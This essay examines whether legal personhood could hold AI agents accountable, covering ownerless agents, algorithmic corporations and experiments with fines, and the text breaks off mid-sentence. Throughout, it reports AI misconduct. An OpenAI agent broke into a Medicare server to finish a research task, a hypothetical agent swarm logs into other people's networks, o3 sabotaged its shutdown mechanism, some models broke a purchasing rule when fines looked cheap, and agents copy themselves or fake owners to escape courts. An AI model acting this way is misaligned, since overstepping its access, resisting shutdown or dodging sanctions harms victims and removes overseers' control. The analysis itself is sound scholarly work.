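# AI Personhood as a Means of Control, and Its Costs for Public Debate and Politics

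## What a legal person is, and how an AI could be treated as one

AI personhood is the idea that an artificial intelligence could count as a person for some purposes, so that it could own money, sign a contract, answer a lawsuit or pay a fine in its own name. Some supporters think AI systems may one day deserve protection for their own sake. Others want courts, regulators and employers to be able to control AI with the tools they already use on people and companies. Opponents reply that personhood would shield the people and firms behind AI systems and fill public debate with speakers who cannot be held responsible for what they say.

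Much of the dispute now concerns AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and can take actions such as sending messages or spending money. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was running internally broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another government body and failed. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had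 documented the incident by 12 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September through an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

Under present law, an AI agent cannot be held responsible for harm it causes. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), said the law cannot ascribe intent or knowledge to an agent because it "has no legal personality". A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expected to be very difficult if the agent had acted in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Lawyers and philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which no human or company can fairly or practically be held responsible.

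The Medicare breach is probably not such a gap. The company is known and solvent, and it has admitted what happened. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told the same outlet that OpenAI could easily have prevented the breach and that Australia ought to prosecute. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a remedy that a government review proposed in November, a "failure to prevent" offence that would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it took no reasonable steps to stop it. This would avoid the problem of proving intent without making the agent a person, but it would work only where there is a company to charge.

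### A bundle of rights and duties

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) takes this definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who noted that in ordinary speech the word usually means a human being. Lawyers call a human being a natural person, whose rights do not depend on usefulness to others. A juristic person is one that the law creates for practical ends. The most familiar is the company, which can own property and sue or be sued separately from its shareholders. Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell the ship if its owners do not appear. Some writers would extend this approach to AI. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its standing as an ancestor of the local Māori people.

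Legal persons do not all have the same rights and duties. An American company has a right to free speech, as Solum noted, and the state may not take its property without compensation, but the company lacks the constitutional rights that belong only to citizens. Personhood is therefore often described as a bundle of rights and duties that a legislature can assign one by one.

The simpler view, that holding any right makes something a person, counts too many things as persons. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people believe the robots feel pain. The robots might then hold a right, but so do animals under cruelty laws, and nobody classifies animals as legal persons. Kurki would be readier to call the robots persons if nobody could own them any longer and the law treated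 an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. Kurki also describes personhood made up purely of burdens, citing courts in the American South that held enslaved people criminally liable while the law denied them nearly everything else. The example is uncomfortable for anybody who wants AI systems to have duties but no rights, at least if the systems turn out to matter morally.

Whether an AI is conscious matters for only some parts of the bundle. In Kurki's account, an entity that can only receive protection, as an infant does, must be of value for its own sake, and an AI's consciousness could well decide whether it qualifies. But a business partner needs to rely on the AI to keep to the contracts it signs, whether or not it consciously understands them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) draws the most permissive conclusion from this, proposing that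 societies put together whatever bundle solves the problem at hand. One of its examples is "sanctionability without suffrage", in which a court can punish an AI but the AI cannot vote. Whether the parts would stay separate once granted depends on politics as much as on legal drafting.

Victims can also be compensated without treating an AI as a legal person. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) argues that an AI's legal status should be kept separate from the question of who pays. Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof of fault, vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm done by an employee, and product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm done by its products. A court can apply all three to harm done by software while treating the software as a thing. Baeyaert concedes that these rules tend to assume a clear chain of causes and a defendant the victim can find,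 and that both may be missing when many parties have contributed to a system.

### Status in law, at work and in conversation

"Treating an AI as a person" covers several largely unrelated practices. One is granting the AI legal status, by statute or court ruling, so that it can hold property or appear as a defendant.

A firm can also manage an AI as if it were an employee. It gives the AI a defined job, access to only some systems, and a human supervisor who checks its work. If the AI performs badly, the firm withdraws its access, which is roughly the equivalent of dismissal. No law has to change for this. The firm remains the principal, meaning the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts, and a victim would still sue the firm.

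People can also treat an AI as a person in conversation. They thank a chatbot, confide in it, argue with it or reply to its posts as they would to a neighbour's, sometimes without knowing that it is software. They need no permission to do this, and it gives the AI no rights.

An AI can have legal status without people relating to it as a person, and people can relate to it as a person without it having legal status. A company is a legal person, but hardly anyone relates to it as they would to a friend, while a companion chatbot may be the most personal presence in somebody's day and have no standing in any court. A quasi-person is an AI that people treat as a person for some purposes, in law or in practice, without the full status. Leibo and colleagues discuss personhood both as a problem, where designers exploit the human habit of seeing persons in things, and as a solution, where legal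 status gives courts something to sanction. In their view, communities confer every kind of personhood, which partly removes the distinction between natural and legal persons. The distinction between law and conversation still matters for control, because Parliament can repeal a statute that made an AI a legal person but has no comparable means of stopping people from talking to software as though it were a person.

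### Identification, reasons and sanction

Advocates of personhood as a means of control want it to provide accountability. An accountable person can be identified, has to give reasons for their actions, and can be sanctioned for them. Each of these conditions works differently for a human than for a company.

Humans are the easiest to identify because each has one body, a name and usually a government document linking the two. A company has no body, so the law relies on a public register, a headquarters and a designated agent for official dealings. These arrangements give humans and companies what Leibo and colleagues call addressability, meaning that others can find them, communicate with them and make them bear consequences. An AI agent lacks addressability by default, and its operator can copy, rename or delete it within seconds.

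A court can demand reasons from a human directly, by summoning them as a witness, questioning them under oath and comparing their answers with the evidence. A company can answer only through its officers and records. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI's staff explained the agent's conduct and attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Much of this was voluntary. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently decide whether to report such a breach, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

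Sanctions can take away a person's money, liberty, work or reputation. A court can't imprison a company, but it can fine it or order its dissolution, and Solum observed that punishing a company means punishing its owners. Under limited liability, the owners can lose only what they put in, so a company with few assets may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little to pay for the harm it causes and the threat of a lawsuit no longer deters it. Sanctions also require someone to start the process. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

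At every stage, a company is accountable because there are people in it who receive the lawsuit, explain what the company did, and lose money when it is fined. Baeyaert treats this as the main difference between companies and AI systems, and it is why the precedent of the company supports AI personhood less than advocates sometimes suppose. An AI that was a legal person on its own would have a company's legal form without the people who make a company accountable, unless the law required some.

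### From a software trustee to a company without members

Legal scholars were discussing the problem long before AI agents existed. In a 1992 article, Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who holds and manages property for another's benefit, and imagined the change coming in stages. At first, a program helps a human trustee invest and make payments. Later, people who set up trusts require the trustee to follow the program's investment advice because it invests better than humans do, and the trustee does little more than sign documents. Finally, someone names the program itself as trustee, to save the human trustee's fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

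One of the two objections Solum took up was that a program could neither compensate anybody nor be punished. Insurance might solve the problem of compensation, perhaps at a lower price than for a human trustee, but punishment was harder. Solum set deterrence aside because a program built to run trusts could not steal, but acknowledged in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. The Medicare agent, which broke into a server to complete a harmless research task, fits that exception. The other theories of punishment did not help much either. It seemed to make no sense to say that a trust program deserved to suffer, and Solum could not see what lesson human trustees would draw from seeing one switched off.

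The other objection concerned judgment. Suppose a trust instructs its trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then the revolution comes. A human trustee would stop buying, but a program might continue because the prices were low. In 1992 Solum thought AI would not soon be able to cope with such surprises. It now can, at least in part (the Medicare agent changed its target when the first one resisted), so this objection has lost much more of its force than the one about punishment.

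In a second thought experiment, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake, including the right not to be owned. Solum argued that consciousness and feeling would matter to this claim, whereas the trustee only had to be able to do the job. He gave no verdict on personhood, and wrote that an answer would have to wait until everyday dealings with AI made the question urgent.

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other options and only for the long run, a legal status under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution created no such status, but more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea in April 2018. They argued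 that the proposal overrated what robots could do and that no existing model of personhood fitted. In their view, a status modelled on that of a natural person would give a robot human rights, and one modelled on that of a company would not work because a company needs humans to represent and direct it.

The Commission did not take up the idea. Baeyaert describes a turn towards rules that sort AI systems by risk and place duties on the people and firms that build and use them. Baeyaert finds the same reluctance to recognise AI as a legal person in the United States and China, and also counts the Commission's 2025 withdrawal of its planned AI Liability Directive as part of the retreat from AI personhood. This last example is less convincing, because the directive dealt with claims against human and corporate defendants and would not have given AI legal status.

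By then the American law professor Shawn Bayern had argued, in articles from 2014 onwards, that software could run a company without new legislation. His method uses the limited liability company, an American business form whose members can arrange its affairs largely as they like. A human founds the company as its only member and puts money or other property into it. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and resigns. The company is still a legal person that can own property and make contracts, but it has no human members and a program runs it. However, a model statute on which many American states have drawn dissolves a company after ninety days without members. Bayern read that rule as a default that the operating agreement can override. His reading is open to challenge, and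 some lawmakers now want to authorise companies run by AI while others want to prohibit them. The open letter assumed that every company has humans behind it, but if Bayern is right, this is only a custom and a founder could set up a company to run without them.

A program in that position could be sued and fined, but it is far from obvious that it would care. Solum asked what would even count as punishing one. Kurki answers that an AI with goals needs neither fear nor self-interest to be deterred, because it would avoid conduct likely to get it disabled and so unable to pursue those goals. The case for AI personhood depends on two questions. The first is whether Kurki's answer holds for actual AI agents, and more generally whether legal tools built for people and companies work on them. The second is how much the status would harm public life by keeping blame from reaching the humans responsible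 and by letting machines into the public sphere, the shared space where citizens speak, reply and form opinions about common affairs.

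## Personhood as a way to hold ownerless AI systems responsible

Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, make the fullest case for personhood as a means of control. As philosophical pragmatists, they judge a concept by its usefulness and set aside disputes whose outcome would make no practical difference. They think a society should ask how people can identify a particular AI, and which duties and rights would be useful to give it in a particular setting. They see little point in arguing about what an AI really is.

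The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can split ownership into separate rights, so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. Leibo and colleagues, who take her work as their model, would split personhood in the same way. To fine an AI, a court has to be able to find it and take something from it, which doesn't require giving the AI a vote. They think consciousness also has little bearing on whether an AI can do a job. Suppose a woman's will names as executor an AI trained on her personal data. Her heirs would want to know whether it is faithful to her wishes, competent with money and hard to manipulate, and finding out whether it consciously forms intentions would not tell them that. Leibo and colleagues accept that there are also good arguments for having a human approve the AI's decisions. Their reasoning is more persuasive about debts than about guilt,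 because many people think it makes sense to blame only someone who could understand what they did wrong.

One proposed bundle of rights and duties, for an agent that pursues a fixed goal, is the "Chartered Autonomous Entity". It would have the right to own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, operate transparently, avoid harm to wider systems and maintain itself. A temporary version would lose the right to exist indefinitely and would have to delete itself under set conditions. This version better fits the argument for holding ownerless AI responsible. A court can collect a debt from an AI only if the AI has property, but a right to exist indefinitely doesn't help the creditor and could stop the court from shutting down a dangerous agent.

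### An agent that outlives its owner

When an ordinary machine such as a car causes harm, the driver or the manufacturer is usually held responsible. Leibo and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent may have neither an operator nor an identifiable maker. Its code may come from scattered volunteers who knew nothing about the business it ended up in. Even where companies built the agent, one may have trained the underlying model, another adapted it and a third supplied the data.

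Being unable to prove fault is a different problem from having nobody to sue. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) gives accidents with self-driving cars and the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse involving trading algorithms, as examples of responsibility gaps. In both, a claimant could probably have named the companies involved, and the hard part was showing that any of them had done wrong. Strict liability can solve that problem, but only if there is a company to sue.

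The main example in Leibo and colleagues' paper is of this harder kind. Somebody builds an agent that earns money online and pays its own server bills. After the owner dies, the agent keeps running because it still pays its bills. Years later it causes harm, perhaps by manipulating a market. The victim cannot sue the dead owner, or the agent, which is not a legal person. If no heir knows that the agent exists, the victim has nobody to sue.

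Leibo and colleagues expect such cases to become common. That depends first on whether agents can cover their costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is an agent's expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends in that period on running its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with those earnings and that model would have about $32 left for its other costs.

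The margin has probably widened since. Qu and colleagues wrote that agents still struggled, citing the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects in which the best agent had succeeded on only 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% on the index for the company's newest public model.

But money alone does not make an agent ownerless. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet still depends on models and servers that their operators can switch off (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 and described in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), may be the closest thing to Leibo and colleagues' example. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. They run on hardware that can seal an agent's cryptographic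 keys so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them.

### Arresting a ship and arresting software

Leibo and colleagues look for a solution in the maritime practice of suing the ship itself. A ship can do great damage and then sail away, and its owner may be a shell company in a country whose courts will not cooperate. The claimant can therefore bring an action *in rem* (against a thing). The authorities arrest the ship, which keeps it in port. Its owners can then contest the claim in court and pay whatever they turn out to owe. If they stay away, the proceeds from selling the ship or its cargo go towards the claim.

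An action against an AI agent would work similarly. The agent would first need an address, such as an entry in a public register or a cryptographic identity, so that the claimant could name it and the court could confirm its identity. The court could then seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software, which presumably means stopping it from running. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that agents should need a registered title to do business. A court could revoke the title, which would end the agent's right to trade even if nobody could find the machine it ran on.

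None of this guarantees that the victim gets paid. If an agent with $50,000 does $200,000 of damage, seizing everything it has covers a quarter of the loss. For agents with a known owner, Leibo and colleagues borrow from Roman law the *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with and that capped the owner's liability. The modern version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it could operate. An ownerless agent needs such a reserve even more, because the victim has nobody else to collect from.

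The analogy with ships has two weaknesses. First, arrest puts pressure on owners who want their ship back, and an ownerless agent has nobody to pressure. A court could still sell the software, but copied software may fetch very little. Second, the procedure does not depend on the ship being a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the action *in rem* as a way to give a plaintiff relief when the defendant is unknown or out of reach, and says that modern law does not use it to recognise objects as persons. A legislature could therefore allow courts to arrest software and still class it as a thing. A pragmatist might reply that the label hardly matters if the arrest works, but that also weakens the case for personhood, which would then have to rest on what arrest cannot provide, mainly the agent's ability to own its reserve and be bound by its contracts.

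### Requiring a human owner instead

A simpler rule would require every AI to have a registered human or company as its owner or guardian. An owner can sell or destroy an AI, while a guardian would manage it for the AI's benefit, much as directors manage a company. Leibo and colleagues argue that this rule would fall short because an owner may escape liability by claiming they neither controlled nor foresaw what the AI did. They add that the rule fails when the owner dies or hides behind anonymous companies.

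The first reason is weaker, because strict liability would remove that defence. The second is more serious, and Hu and Fangting explore it through speculative design, in a fictional technical standard dated 2035. The standard requires every agent on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

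Hu and Fangting then attacked their own rule, using language models to help play both sides. Forged proof of death let a thief take agents from an owner who was still alive. In the last round, an agent paid people to pass identity checks on its behalf, invented a human owner on paper and in effect inherited itself. The exercise shows how such a rule could fail, but not how often agents would try this. Hu and Fangting admit that the standard would bind only those who chose to follow it.

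Someone who hides an agent from a register of owners can also hide it from a register of AI persons. Hu and Fangting think personhood would confirm the agent's ownerless condition, since as a person it could be taxed and sued "but it could also inherit".

Property law can also deal with a missing owner by assigning a new one. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would give an untraceable agent on a firm's private server to that firm. An agent on a public cloud service would go to whoever first gained decrypted access to it, much as a wild animal belongs to its captor. Governments or charities could pay a bounty for malicious agents that nobody wants. Fagan rejects personhood as an alternative because an AI person could create untraceable agents of its own, have them do the work and secretly collect the money, just as a human owner might.

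Fagan's scheme handles future harm better than past harm. Captors would have less reason to capture an agent if they had to take on its old debts, but if they didn't, earlier victims would go unpaid. Compulsory insurance, taken out while the agent still had its first owner, would help those victims more.

A named heir, a compulsory reserve and a power to assign new owners would together address most of the problems that Leibo and colleagues want personhood to solve. The hardest case for these rules is a useful agent that people do not want to lose. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that many parties trust to settle their disputes and that keeps running after its owner dies. Giving it to whoever captured it first might destroy the impartiality that made it valuable. A limited legal status with a human guardian would suit it better, but the argument for personhood started by assuming that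 no such human was available.

### A company set up as a precaution

Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, bases the case for limited personhood on uncertainty about whether AI systems matter morally. A society that wrongly treats an AI as morally important wastes money and creates needless regulation. The opposite mistake may cause suffering and, if the AI is powerful enough, provoke it into acting against humans. Brensing considers the second mistake much worse and harder to undo, and concludes that institutions for AI should be in place before that uncertainty is resolved.

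The proposed institution is a pair of companies. An AI runs the operating company from day to day and can hold assets and make contracts through it. A holding company, controlled by a natural person, owns and directs the operating company, bears ultimate liability, and can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. Certain events, such as a crime or a serious security breach, would immediately suspend the AI's autonomy, while a persistent lack of revenue would trigger a review. Brensing was developing a pilot in Cyprus in 2026.

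The structure is partly a reply to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and her co-authors, who object that personhood would let firms shift responsibility onto machines. Brensing answers that the holding company can be held liable, and that courts can look behind a company set up to evade the law. This protects victims only if the holding company has money or a court is willing to look behind such a company.

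The plan does little to solve the problem of ownerless agents, because it depends on a human at the top who can die or disappear like any other owner. It also fits poorly with the argument for it, which is that we should protect AI to avoid making a conscious being suffer, yet the holding company keeps the power to switch the AI off. Half of the AI company's net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. Brensing presents the structure as neutral about the moral status of AI, but it would help pay for a campaign on the subject.

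### Copies that escape the court

The most serious problem with the case for AI personhood is that software can be copied. Humans cannot easily change their bodies or relationships to avoid punishment, an obstacle Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction", but an AI agent faces almost none. It could copy itself before a court seized it, obtain new credentials and carry on, like directors who abandon an indebted company and start the same business under another name. Qu and colleagues note that an agent tied to one server stops when that server does, even if it has plenty of money. Once an agent can set up copies faster than others can take them down, switching off any single machine does little to stop it.

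Leibo and colleagues reply that institutions would have to create the friction artificially. Each agent could have a permanent, non-transferable identity, backed by money that it would forfeit for misconduct. A register could record which agent created which, so that a copy inherited its parent's bad reputation or started on probation. They also describe a more collective system, inspired by Confucian ethics, in which an agent could operate only as part of a recognised organisation with supervisors and peers. If the agent did harm, its supervisors might face extra monitoring, and a copy that escaped would need another organisation to risk admitting it.

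Both systems rely on the companies that supply the underlying models. There are few such companies, and they are easy to identify, because training a leading model is so expensive. They could refuse to serve an agent without valid registration. This is probably the most practical part of the reply, but anyone can get around it by running a model whose weights are available for download. Leibo and colleagues accept that sanctioned agents might end up in an informal economy, much as medieval outlaws lived beyond the law's protection. These agents would lose access to the most desirable models and to law-abiding trading partners. That may be enough to contain an agent that needs respectable customers, but it is much less likely to contain one that makes its money from fraud.

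Even a court that has identified the right agent faces the problem Solum raised of how to punish a program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls AI personhood possible but problematic because AI systems have no humanlike bodies or feelings for punishment to act on. Leibo and colleagues value sanctions for other reasons as well. Withdrawing an agent's registration removes a faulty system from the market whether or not the system experiences this as punishment, and a sanction can also correct an agent that learns from it. Advocates of companies run by AI have a fuller theory of what might deter an agent with goals and assets.

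### Rival AIs that police one another

David Brin, a science fiction writer and physicist by training, would tie an AI's identity to hardware because he expects AI systems to learn to forge purely digital identities. In his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes that every AI above a certain level of ability should keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of computer memory. The AI could work anywhere, but customers and other AIs could query the kernel to check who they were dealing with. They could refuse to do business if the check failed, as it would for a copy without a kernel. Less capable AIs would need a more capable one to vouch for them.

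Brin doubts that human regulators could keep up with advanced AI, so he proposes that AIs watch one another. An AI that exposed another's misconduct would earn rewards such as extra memory or processing power. He compares this to how rival lawyers, businesses and scientists keep one another in check, and Brin (2026) repeats his claim that such competition is the only method that has ever tamed human predators. The AIs would have to be truly separate, and Brin (2023) warns on his blog that they cannot be rivals if a corporation controls them.

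The rewards could undermine the scheme, because Brin wants the competitors to be roughly equal in strength, and an AI that won extra computing power for each successful accusation would become stronger than the others. The AIs might also do better by colluding than by informing on one another, and someone would still have to judge whether an accusation was true. Brin declines to design the courts and says he does not know whether the plan would work. The bundle that Leibo and colleagues propose can leave out the vote, whereas Brin suggests that the prospect of citizenship might persuade AIs to cooperate, since no democracy could give votes to beings that copy themselves at will.

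## Companies run by AI as a way to identify and deter AI agents

Brin's scheme depends on each AI having an identity that others can check, but software has no obvious place to attach one. An agent's copies can split a job, merge their results and vanish within minutes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that a court has to know which AI caused a harm before it can decide who should pay for it. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run.

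They explain the problem with a story set in 2030. Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, offers to speed up a householder's slow internet connection, and the householder accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the connection, others consult a service built on an OpenAI model, and a group of cheap agents running Qwen, an open-source Chinese model, examines the router and nearby networks. Twenty minutes later Amazon's Alexa, which manages the house, announces that the connection could be improved by 60%. The householder declines to read the details.

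Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. One or more of the AIs had found access points with default passwords and logged in. Claude investigates and reports that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an outside network-mapping service, and that something calling itself a particular build of Claude had approved the connection. Nobody recognises that build. The Qwen agents stopped running months ago, and the other systems say they stayed within their instructions. A prosecutor could count one AI, eighteen if each copy of Claude is separate, or dozens.

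### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI's act to a human principal, so that a court can ask whether the householder, MeshBoost's owner or a stranger was at fault. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent with stable goals from another, so that a penalty for the break-in falls on the agent that chose to commit it.

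Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans liable for what AI agents do would not remove the need for thick identity. They compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The retailer may be liable if a manager ordered the killings or ignored warnings, but the law also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have prevented the deaths by not carrying it out. An AI agent's goals come from its training, its provider's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and no human sees the result in full. A user who supervised every step would lose the benefit of delegating. The comparison is limited, though, because a developer can retrain a model, whereas Walmart can't change an employee's character. Pressure on developers may therefore achieve more than the example suggests.

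A penalty also deters an AI only if it sets back that AI's goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for her sister, punishing Anna will not restrain her. If each twin is instead satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and sign her own property over to Betty before a court can take it, and only punishing both will deter them. Copies of an AI might resemble either pair of twins, and an observer cannot easily tell which from the copies' behaviour.

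### A certificate for every act

An A-corp would have the usual legal powers of a company. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. This is the main difference from the memberless company Bayern described. Owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could hold them personally liable in some cases, such as when they had left the company with too little money.

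When an employee signs a contract for an ordinary company, a court can ask who hired that person and with what authority. AI agents have no legal identity, so Arbel and colleagues rely on cryptography. The company's first AI manager receives a private key, a secret code that produces signatures others can check but not forge. Anything signed with it counts as the company's act. The manager can give other agents tokens, which are weaker credentials that expire or cover only certain acts. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might have a token to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might have a token to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check that the token covered the transaction, without needing to know whether it had dealt with the same agent before.

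A public register would list each company's owners and public key, so checking an agent's token would take milliseconds. The register could also show the limits of an agent's authority, such as signing contracts of up to $10,000 in one market until a given date. A company could not escape liability by blaming a rogue agent that held a valid token, because the law would not treat the agent as separate from the company.

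Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, and a money launderer prefers partners who leave no trace. They would eventually require AI agents to use a registered A-corp for significant public actions, and would penalise businesses that failed to check for registration. A lighter version would start with areas such as finance and health care.

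The certificate works well when an agent buys or signs something, because the other party asks to see it. It is much less useful against break-ins. The intruder didn't need a company number to get into the contractor's router in the story or the real Medicare server, and an agent that meant to trespass would be unlikely to provide one. Investigators would have to trace the agent through something it bought or the computers it ran on. Requiring cloud providers to know their customers would help with that, but it would help just as much if the customer were an ordinary company.

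### Why an AI manager might guard the company's money

No register can record an agent's goals, so thick identity has to be established another way. Arbel and colleagues start from their "resource constraint thesis", which holds that an agent pursuing any goal needs money, permissions and, above all, the computing power to run. If an A-corp holds these resources, a court can make the agent's goal harder to reach by taking them. The threat of this can deter an agent that feels no fear, as Kurki argued about disabling an AI.

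From this, they infer how a manager would run the company. Suppose one copy of Claude holds the key and wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to book Copenhagen. If the first copy hands over the key, the second may spend the money on its own trip, and the first has no legal remedy. The first copy therefore starts the second on small jobs, such as comparing the prices of cars to the airport, and extends its authority as trust grows. It can also employ agents with different aims by letting them use a little of the company's resources for their own projects. Control ends up with agents that share the same goals, so the company behaves like a single agent without anyone outside having to find out what those goals are.

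Some managers will choose badly, and Arbel and colleagues expect their companies to fail. Two agents with rival aims and full access to a company would race to spend its money, and it would soon be unable to pay for compute. Companies whose managers work together would survive. Arbel and colleagues sum up this idea by calling A-corps "markets for personal identity".

Selection of this kind favours companies that hold together, even if they break the law. A group of agents united in fraud would survive for as long as it avoided detection. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a related problem for any approach based on sanctions, in which an AI that aims to make as much profit as the law allows might find loopholes that humans never notice and so never close.

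### Short tasks, human owners and identical managers

The argument also holds only if agents have a use for resources in the future. If an agent's only goal is to book a flight in January, a fine in March won't deter it from using fraud to get the ticket. A fine is more likely to deter an agent that runs a warehouse year after year, because paying it would leave less money for stock. Companies with short-sighted managers would eventually go bankrupt, but only after they had caused harm.

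The company's human owners can withdraw its money as dividends or close it. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner has no natural reason to let an AI spend profits on its own aims, but they suggest that the owner of a successful company might still give its AI a kind of salary by letting it use some assets. Without such a salary, a fine matters to the AI only where its goals overlap with the owner's. The owner then wants to avoid the fine too, so the case for sanctioning the AI directly rests on the AI being better placed to prevent the harm.

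The problem of the twins arises again if copies of one model manage many A-corps. If the copies care only that one of them succeeds, bankrupting a single company would barely affect them, and they could keep the risky work in one company and the money in another. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can govern copies whether or not they care about one another, as long as they are in the same A-corp, but the resource argument doesn't show that they would be. The cost of registration would discourage an AI from founding a company for every task, but thousands of unconnected owners might all choose the same popular model. A court would then have to punish all their companies, including those of owners who had done nothing wrong, or accept that the penalty would not deter the copies.

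Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence on how models regard their copies. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, which is the harder case for their scheme.

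### Fines in simulated offices and markets

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, shares Solum's doubt about punishing software, because AI agents do not value money or freedom by default. Arbel and colleagues deny that their proposal treats software as human. When they say an AI wants something, they mean only that it acts in ways that tend to bring it about, and changes its behaviour when the drawbacks of acting that way change. They have put a simulation online so that sceptics can vary the legal penalties and see how language models respond. The few controlled experiments so far test simulated penalties on AI agents, not the seizure of a real A-corp's assets.

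Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. They set up twelve language models as a company's purchasing assistant and asked each to choose a supplier of printer toner. The assistant's instructions included a state regulation requiring the use of suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and took two. The researchers ran each combination of model, wording and penalty 25 times.

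When the regulation was a plain command with no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same amount the company would save by breaking the rule. Five models still complied every time, but compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a well-known study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

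Gemini's behaviour partly supports Arbel and colleagues, because the model responded to the size and likelihood of a fine that its employer would pay. But when the wording made certification optional and the fine was large and likely, Gemini chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, although the expected fine was well above the saving from using an uncertified one. If a legislature set fines on the assumption that AI managers are rational, the results could differ greatly from model to model.

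Other pressures mattered at least as much. In a version with softer wording and the small fine, news that another company had been fined raised compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92%. An urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or below. The first result is encouraging for regulators, who could deter many agents by publicising a single case. Disapproval alone may not work as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that agents report one another's breaches and restrict their dealings with offenders, but concedes that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

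Okamoto and colleagues told the models about fines without collecting any. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, did collect them, in a simulated market where two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. Firms in this position can collude without a word by taking one product each. The researchers state a condition for deterring them:

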